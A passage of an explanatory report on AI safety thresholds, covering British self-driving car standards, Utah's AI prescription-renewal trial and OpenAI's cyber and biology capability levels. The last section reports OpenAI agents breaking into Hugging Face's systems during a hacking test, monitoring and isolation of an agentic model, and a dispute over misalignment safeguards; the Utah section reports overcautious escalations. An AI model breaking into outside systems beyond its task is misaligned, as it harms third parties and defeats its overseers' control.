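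e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 / *r* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

At the human rate, about three people would die over that distance on average, so a fleet with no deaths would probably be safer than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. If one person died along the way, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total to give the same confidence.

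The test would also fail many good fleets. A fleet with half the human death rate could expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only about a 22 per cent chance of passing by recording none. The distance would be longer in Britain, where about 1,600 people die on the roads each year over some 330 billion vehicle miles, less than half the American rate used in the calculation. A British fleet would need more than 600 million miles, and still more to match careful drivers, who presumably cause fewer deaths than average. After a large software update, it would also be unclear how many of the old miles still counted.

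Less severe crashes are more common, so a fleet needs far fewer miles to show a difference. The best-known results come from Waymo, Alphabet's American robotaxi company. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with injured cyclists. Waymo later extended the comparison on its website to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes.

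Waymo's staff wrote the 56.7-million-mile study, but it passed peer review and used crash reports that companies must file with the American road-safety regulator. Serious crashes are rare, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be easily explained by chance. The study covers too few miles to support the same conclusion about deaths, since even an average American driver would have a 54 per cent chance of driving that far without one.

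The insurer Swiss Re carried out a separate study with Waymo, using Waymo's data. It compared insurance claims, which depend less on what the police record. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers in general. They had 86 and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven cars with features such as automatic emergency braking, so little of the difference is due to Waymo's cars being newer.

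All these comparisons are with actual drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas the British standard requires a comparison with careful drivers. Waymo came closer to that in 2022, when it simulated a model driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5 per cent and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. This is encouraging, but Waymo designed both the model driver and the test. The results also provide little evidence about other companies' cars, or about how Waymo's own would handle narrow British streets and traffic on the left. The draft principles therefore require comparisons with British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

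### Should the standard be higher?

Several respondents thought matching a careful human driver was too low a standard. They pointed out that people expect much more of railways and airlines than of car drivers, and that machines can watch in every direction and never get tired. A survey by DG Cities, one of the firms behind the workshops, found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support.

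Another reason for caution is that a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars on the same day, whereas a driver who misjudges a cyclist's speed affects one car. But a higher standard for the average car would not necessarily catch a rare fault. Close monitoring and the power to suspend a fleet quickly seem better suited to that risk, and the Act provides for both.

The main argument for the lower standard is that waiting would lead to more deaths. The department notes that human error contributed to 88 per cent of recorded collisions in 2020. Automated cars would not necessarily prevent that share of collisions, since they will make errors of their own. But if they are even somewhat safer than people, keeping them off the road leaves those journeys to worse drivers. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled the effect in the United States. In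 most of their scenarios, allowing automated cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The difference reached hundreds of thousands of lives over some decades.

How convincing this is depends on how much the first cars would improve after they arrive. Suppose driverless cars would replace a tenth of British driving, in which about 160 people a year now die. Cars that were 20 per cent safer would save 32 lives a year. A stricter standard might delay them by two years but make them 50 per cent safer, saving 80 lives a year. The delay would mean 64 more deaths, but the safer cars would then save an extra 48 lives a year, making up for those deaths in about 16 months. If the early cars never improved, the stricter standard would save many more lives in the long run. But if they would have become 50 per cent safer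 within two years anyway, the delay would lead to 64 more deaths and save no extra lives afterwards.

Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve faster once they are on the road, which favours starting early. But a terrible early crash could slow that improvement if it turned the public against the technology. The department expects a higher standard to cause delay, but its consultation paper gives no estimate of how long the delay would be or how many more people would die as a result. Without those estimates, the argument supports avoiding long delays more than it supports this particular standard.

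Average casualty figures can also hide increased harm to one group. A fleet could reduce total casualties by saving many drivers and passengers while injuring more cyclists. The draft's requirement that vehicles avoid any "disproportionate increase" in risk to one group seems to allow some increase. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Lucie Clinch and Julian Chamberlayne of the law firm Stewarts criticise the instruction to be "considerate around" vulnerable people as weaker than the standard itself. They want the vehicles to take active steps to reduce risk, though they accept that this may be too ambitious at first.

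Local authorities may apply standards of their own, so a taxi that drives well enough for the Secretary of State could still be refused consent in London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists road danger, congestion, accessibility and passengers' safety from one another among the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services.

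### Who answers for the driving

Technical approval under the UN regulation lets a manufacturer sell a vehicle, while authorisation under the British Act moves legal responsibility for the driving away from the person in the car. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the company that developed it or its software. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of keeping the vehicle up to the standard. The car does not need legal personality, because there is always a company to hold responsible.

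Suppose a car speeds through motorway roadworks with an authorised self-driving feature switched on. The woman at the wheel, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", commits no offence, because she is not responsible for how the car drives. She must still be fit to drive, stay awake and not use her phone. She must also pay tolls, insure the car and make sure that any children wear seatbelts. She would lose her protection if she had tampered with the car to make it drive itself somewhere it was not authorised to.

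If the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it must ask the user-in-charge to take over and give her enough time to do so. Once that time has run out, she is liable for the driving again, even if she has not touched the wheel. The car must also be able to deal safely with a driver who doesn't respond, and if it fails to, she is not liable for the result. In court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the time to take over had not run out.

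Other vehicles will have nobody at the wheel, and their passengers will have no driving duties. A licensed operator has to oversee each journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

The speeding car has committed a "traffic infraction", which the Act defines as anything that would be an offence, or bring a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. Some driving offences depend on what the driver knew or intended, so the Act assumes that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind.

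The Secretary of State can then order the company to prevent similar infractions, compensate road users or pay a penalty. Ministers can also suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation after a single infraction. These are civil sanctions. A human driver who kills someone by driving dangerously may go to prison, but the company is not guilty of dangerous driving when its car kills someone in the same way. Companies can, however, commit a crime by withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false safety information. The explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* justify these offences on the ground that the whole system depends on companies being candid.

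The standard does not protect anybody yet, because ministers have not authorised any vehicle. Since 3 September 2026, passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis through Uber, using software from the British company Wayve, but a licensed safety driver sits behind the wheel. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the London law firm Anthony Gold, considers what happens if one of these taxis injures someone. Under a 2018 Act, insurers must compensate people hurt by a car that is driving itself, even if nobody was at fault. But that rule covers only cars that no one has to monitor, so it probably doesn't apply to taxis with a safety driver. An injured passenger might then have to prove that somebody was negligent, and could find it hard to show whether that was the safety driver or the people who wrote the software.

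## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah launched a trial in which an AI system decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions. Doctors who work for Doctronic, the company behind the system, still check each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The plan is to relax these checks in stages, much as hospitals gradually give junior doctors more freedom.

### What the agreement allows

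American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive particular state rules for a single company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Doctronic applied, and in October 2025 signed a twelve-month contract with the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

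The signed contract is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. It lets the system authorise renewals for Utah residents. The division promises not to treat this as practising without a licence, and it waives some telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. It also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the system's renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Federal law, privacy law and patients' right to sue still apply.

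To renew a prescription for a drug such as lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine, a patient creates an account, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks her prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change her dose or start a new drug. It must pass her to a doctor if the records conflict, her answers suggest a complication or she asks for a human. The fee at launch was four dollars, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

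The list of about 190 drugs includes painkillers such as ibuprofen, antidepressants, blood thinners and birth control pills. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances (drugs with a risk of abuse, such as opioids), injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not absolute, since the memo proposes that Doctronic should have current laboratory results on file before it renews certain blood thinners, and a recent blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate for headaches.

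### The stages and their pass marks

For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. From then on, doctors review a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent.

Becker's and a lawyer, Zinsmaster (2026), in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, initially reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug during the first stage. The signed agreement requires checks for only 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take. The state later adopted a rule similar to the one reported. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, once it reaches 250 filled prescriptions and the office approves.

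The new rule is a large improvement on the original, under which 250 cases spread evenly over the list would have meant little more than one per drug. The agreement sorts the drugs into about nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If the state's groups match these classes, doctors will have to check more than 2,000 prescriptions before the whole list reaches the second stage.

The agreement lists the "physician concordance rate", meaning how often doctors agree with the system, as a benchmark for moving on. It sets no minimum rate, but two later agreements do. Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs for stable patients. Doctors must agree with more than 98 per cent of its first 250 decisions and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the agreement. Nolla Health, which joined in October 2026, prescribes topical acne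 treatments. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives Nolla's minimum as 95 per cent.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
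| Doctors review a sample | 5 to 10% each month | Random sample each month | At least 10% |
| Agreement required | No figure | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stop" |

A "hard stop" is a patient whom the system must refer to a doctor because the drug would be unsuitable. Nolla's second condition is a good idea because an agreement rate alone counts a dangerous prescription and a needless referral as one disagreement each.

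Doctronic was still in the first stage in August 2026, seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A doctor was still approving every renewal, although early reports had said the AI was renewing prescriptions without doctors. The agreement's initial term ran out in October. According to the state's FAQ, the agreement does not renew automatically, and the office decides whether to continue it.

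### What doctors agreed with

In May the state released figures for the trial's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. Reviewers agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. The system escalated the other 28 per cent of cases to doctors, who considered 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious.

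"Agreed" here means only that the reviewer found renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose the woman taking lisinopril has started taking ibuprofen every day, a combination that can damage the kidneys, and doesn't mention it. If the AI's questions don't bring this up, the reviewer may see nothing wrong and approve the renewal, which then counts as agreement. This is a realistic worry, since participants in the Oxford study often left out important symptoms.

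When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. The first doctor accepted 91 per cent of renewals, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases, so the second doctor agreed with the system in about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed. Counting either doctor's approval can only raise the figure. The renewals that the first doctor accepted did not get the same second review, and a second doctor might have questioned some of them.

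The State of Utah reports, in slides for its medical board, that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair defence of the 91 per cent, since the system can't satisfy two doctors who disagree. It also makes Legion's 98 per cent target look odd, because a careful doctor would probably miss it if doctors disagree about one renewal in eleven. Legion's patients may be simpler, or its reviewers may count agreement more generously, but the state's summary of its agreement with Legion gives no basis for the target.

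Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, which gave them a reason to be generous, although the figures don't prove that they were. The state has started an independent review. Doctronic's main earlier evidence has a similar weakness. In its proposal to the state, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time, but the company's two founders co-wrote that study. Urgent care also mostly involves new complaints, whereas the trial covers long-term medication.

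The overcautious escalations are false fails, which take up patients' time. The state welcomed this caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Unless the tuning also makes the system better at telling sound renewals from questionable ones, it will approve more that a doctor would have questioned.

The state's page on the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. Because a doctor approved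 every renewal, the lack of reported serious incidents is much weaker evidence about the safety of the system alone than about its safety under a doctor's supervision.

### What 250 cases can prove

Even if reviewers had agreed with all 250 renewals in the first stage, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the chance of 250 agreements in a row would be about 5 per cent (0.988^250). After another 1,000 cases without a disagreement, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24 per cent, which could still mean 240 disagreements a year for a service that handled 100,000 renewals.

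With a pass mark like Legion's, chance can affect which systems pass. Doctors must agree with the system in more than 98 per cent of 250 cases, which allows at most four disagreements. A system with a long-run agreement rate of 97 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of passing, and one with a rate of 99 per cent has about an 11 per cent chance of failing.

The most serious mistakes are probably also the rarest. An error that endangers one patient in 1,000 has a 78 per cent chance of not appearing among the first 250, and a 29 per cent chance of not appearing among the first 1,250. Later sampling is also unreliable. If 12 such errors occurred in a year, reviewers who checked a random 5 per cent of cases would have a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one. Checking 10 per cent would raise this to 72 per cent.

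More cases would help, but they would still measure only agreement. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to work independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the system misses important problems, causes medication errors or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warned of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. A reviewer who approves dozens of sensible renewals in a row may become less likely to notice a bad one, which would raise the agreement rate even though the checking had become less reliable.

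### The medical board's objection

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing, asked for the trial to be suspended immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, eight doctors and three physician assistants. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to check whether the drug still works, whether the dose is right and whether other drugs now interfere with it.

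The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They also complained that the board should have agreed its letter in a public meeting. The department told the broadcaster KUER that state law had not required it to consult the board (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*).

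The state seems to be right about its legal powers, but it introduced the trial poorly. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, told reporters that he and his colleagues learned about it from the news. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) adds that the five-member board of AI specialists overseeing the programme included no doctors. In its reply, the state mentioned doctors' suggestions for changing the plan, but didn't say whether those doctors thought it should go ahead.

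The two sides also judged the system against different standards. The board described what a careful doctor should do at each renewal. In its May memo, the AI office said that in practice a doctor who may not know the patient often works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. In the office's view, requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record would therefore hold it to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill don't meet. British ministers faced a similar choice over whether to compare self-driving vehicles with a careful driver or an average one.

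For patients with no regular doctor, the office's comparison is the more useful one, since they may otherwise go without their medicine. The memo cites an estimate that 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular doctor. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic mainly deals with. The office also lacks good figures on how thoroughly doctors review ordinary renewals, so it can't show that the system is as safe as doctors are.

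Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the doctor who wrote the original prescription gets no alert when Doctronic renews it, although other doctors can find the renewal through Surescripts. This could disadvantage patients who have a regular doctor. The memo recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note their reasons if they refuse both.

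The board has gained some influence since April. It now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. The board still has no veto, and one argument against giving it one is that doctors have a financial interest in who else may prescribe.

### Liability and federal law

Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, raised two other concerns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget's summary, the contract doesn't make clear how far Doctronic is accountable if its mistakes injure patients, and companies may significantly change a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

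The first concern was well founded. The AI office found that Doctronic's terms of service claimed the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the claim and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. The state's later slides list clearer liability terms among the improvements. According to the state's FAQ, companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money.

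Under the Doctronic agreement, the division, which licenses doctors, will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor for allowing renewals to be issued under their name. Yet the FAQ says that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". An injured patient could still sue the doctor.

It is also unclear whether federal law treats Doctronic's system as a medical device. States license doctors, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic regards its system as part of the practice of medicine. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah professor with degrees in law and medicine, told KUER that it is a medical device. Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

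In January the FDA declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its remit. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah cannot waive federal law, so the trial depends on the state regulator's promise not to enforce its rules and on the FDA's apparent reluctance to enforce federal ones, which could change.

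### First prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more trials. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems. Nolla Health's system goes furthest, because it can issue a patient's first prescription. It judges the severity of a patient's acne from photographs of the face from five angles, then selects from treatments the state has approved in advance. It does not treat severe acne or prescribe pills.

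Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). That is barely above the 95 per cent that the state requires. The system could also meet the requirement to miss no hard stops without being tested much, if few of the first 100 patients need to be stopped.

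The state also signed agreements with two large hospital groups to test AI tools. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that August AI's trial incorporates lessons from Doctronic's. Outside evaluators will vet the trial, which will make better use of health records, and the state will use a new formula to judge which drugs are too risky.

Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, before Doctronic was known to have completed its first stage. This expansion differs from the kind that worried Mello, because the new companies had to apply separately and accept their own limits. A closer test of Mello's concern will come if Doctronic adds drugs to its list. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to do so, and mentioned diabetes drugs and GLP-1 weight-loss drugs.

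### How trainee doctors earn independence

Hospitals have long experience of gradually reducing supervision. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing a doctor's work into activities, such as admitting a patient, that supervisors can hand over one at a time. A trainee can pass through five levels for each activity. At first she only watches, then she acts with a supervisor in the room, and then with one close enough to call. At the fourth level she acts alone, though someone may check her work later, and at the fifth she supervises others.

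Utah's first stage is close to the second of ten Cate's levels, because no renewal is issued without a doctor's approval. The later stages resemble the fourth level, since patients receive their drugs before any doctor looks at the case. No stage corresponds to the third, although the system's escalations are rather like a trainee's calls for help.

In a 2008 study of hospital teams, Tara Kennedy and colleagues found that supervisors deciding whether to trust trainees considered whether they knew their limits, told the truth and were conscientious, as well as whether their answers were correct. Doctronic's escalations provide some evidence about limits, and the reviewers thought most of them appropriate. But a supervisor most wants to know how often a trainee should have called for help and didn't. The 91 per cent figure reflects such cases only where the reviewer could spot the problem from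 the information he had.

Trust in a trainee also carries over from month to month because she remains the same person. A company, however, can replace its AI model overnight, and 250 good decisions by the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. A single software fault can also affect many people at once, as with self-driving cars. But Doctronic must log each decision its system makes, and once engineers find a fault, they can correct it for every patient at once, faster than a hospital could retrain all its doctors.

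### Should states license clinical AI?

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he wants it to meet rigorous standards comparable to those for doctors. In a *Health Affairs* article summarised by TechTarget, he called for common standards for deciding when clinical AI is ready to practise. He argued that medicine adopted such standards to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let AI systems prescribe if both the state and the FDA approved.

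Utah's own agreements are a good argument for common standards. Legion has to reach 98 per cent and then 99, and Nolla has to reach 95. The company with the widest list of drugs, including blood thinners, signed an agreement with no figure. Some variation is reasonable, since the wrong acne cream usually does less harm than the wrong psychiatric drug, but differences in risk can't explain the missing figure.

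One objection is that a medical licence is too broad a model. It allows a doctor to practise almost any kind of medicine and relies on her to stay within her competence. An AI system that handles blood-pressure drugs well may be bad with antidepressants, so its licence would have to name particular tasks. A good exam result would not be enough either, because models that pass medical exams can still fail their users. Once a state added limits on use, trials with real patients and monitoring afterwards, the licence would look much like the FDA's approval of a device. That might be an argument for leaving the job to the FDA, if the agency is willing to do it.

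Updates would also make licensing difficult. Companies might put off fixing known faults if every new version needed a fresh licence, but if no new version needed one, the licence would soon cover a system that nobody had examined. A state could require retesting only after major changes, though it would need to define "major" and rely partly on the company to report such changes.

The American College of Physicians has a more basic objection. It holds that AI should support doctors' judgement and never replace it, which seems to rule out licensing a system to work alone. But in its letter, the College opposes letting AI renew prescriptions on its own "unless and until" independent evidence shows that such renewals are safe and effective and come with appropriate physician oversight. Much of its dispute with Utah is therefore about how much evidence is enough and who should collect it.

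The state now says that outside evaluators will vet all new proposals. Companies can still propose their own benchmarks, which need approval from the AI office and the licensing division.

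## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models also set their own capability thresholds, and they normally don't need anyone's approval. Several have published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has one. The frameworks use restriction thresholds, meaning that a model that reaches one creates extra work for its developer and perhaps a delay. By contrast, a prescribing system in Utah gains freedom when it reaches its threshold.

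OpenAI's levels for cyberattacks are a good example, because the company applied both of them to new models in 2026.

### From a feared harm to a test score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To set a threshold, staff work out what currently prevents such a harm, then describe an AI ability that would remove that obstacle. For example, if a shortage of skilled hackers is what stops small criminal gangs from shutting down hundreds of hospitals at once, the threshold might be the ability to carry out a whole attack without human help.

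OpenAI cannot test a model's hacking ability on real targets such as hospitals, so it uses proxies, including exercises in which the model has to break into a practice system. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have the ability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then weighs the scores with other evidence. It can ask for slower checks, such as trials run by human experts, before it decides whether the model has reached the capability level and recommends safeguards.

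OpenAI tests versions of its models that seldom refuse dangerous requests and gives them the best available tools, so that the scores are not misleadingly low. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

OpenAI sets a threshold for a harm only if the harm meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to it, tests must be able to track it, and it must be severe. It must also be something that could not have been caused with the tools available around 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because of the testing condition, a grave danger can lack a threshold if nobody knows how to measure it. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

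OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its framework, arguing that it needs solutions across society and does not fit the definition of severe harm. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation to its framework. The two companies disagree about what kinds of harm a framework should cover, and better tests would not settle that.

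### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, and a model at Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger.

| | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
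| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

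Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches its High capability threshold, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. It must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The definitions leave a lot to judgement. Two assessors could agree that a model had broken into one browser and one operating system, but disagree about whether that was "many" systems. The standard for safeguards is vaguer still. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the 2025 revision, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards will work. A company that is 70 per cent sure and one that is 99.9 per cent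 sure could both claim to have minimised the risk sufficiently.

### Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High

GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent three months later. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High, the first of these cyber levels.

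On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as having High cybersecurity capability. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. The usual default is to require safeguards only when tests show that a model has reached a level, so a weak test favours the developer. Requiring safeguards in cases of doubt reverses this and gives the developer a reason to test well.

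The release also led the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, to allege that OpenAI had broken its own framework by leaving out protections against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developer's intentions. The framework lists these protections as a requirement for large-scale internal use of a High cyber model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also carry out long operations without human direction.

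The framework mentions that combination in its description of the risk, but not in its list of safeguards. OpenAI's reading is possible, though the Midas Project's seems more natural. No outside body was responsible for deciding which reading was correct.

### How Astra became Critical

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists steps including isolated test environments, encryption of the model and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

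In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not one of them, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes both developments as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and did not restart a large training run for later versions until 28 August.

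On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model two days later, gives more detail.

Astra got a perfect score on a test of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Some of these flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different one and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model at High, and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

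OpenAI's experts then told Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without giving it any advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy they had provided lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

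Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These findings are compatible because the targets were different, but OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results as a reason to stay below Critical. It could also have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many hardened real-world critical systems". It chose the more cautious reading, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

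Reaching Critical had milder consequences than "halt further development" suggests. Smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls, and the public release began 27 days after the first warning. The framework gives examples of safeguards only for High. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI can argue that it kept to the rule, because the halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards, though OpenAI itself decides when it has done so.

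After the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Besides the new security measures, the main change for users was that what they could do with the model depended on whether they had been vetted. Under its ordinary settings, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a trial attack for a known kind of flaw, compared with 92 per cent for vetted defenders in a scheme called Daybreak Blue. The model still has this ability, so the safeguards have to keep it from people who would misuse it.

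### Where the biological cut-offs come from

OpenAI's published cyber results include no single passing score for Critical, so its verdict was an overall judgement. OpenAI relies more on numbers when it assesses biology. It used four tests of laboratory knowledge to decide whether Astra could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat, and took its cut-offs mostly from experts' scores.

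| Test | Source of the cut-off | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology problems | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published methods | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished methods | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

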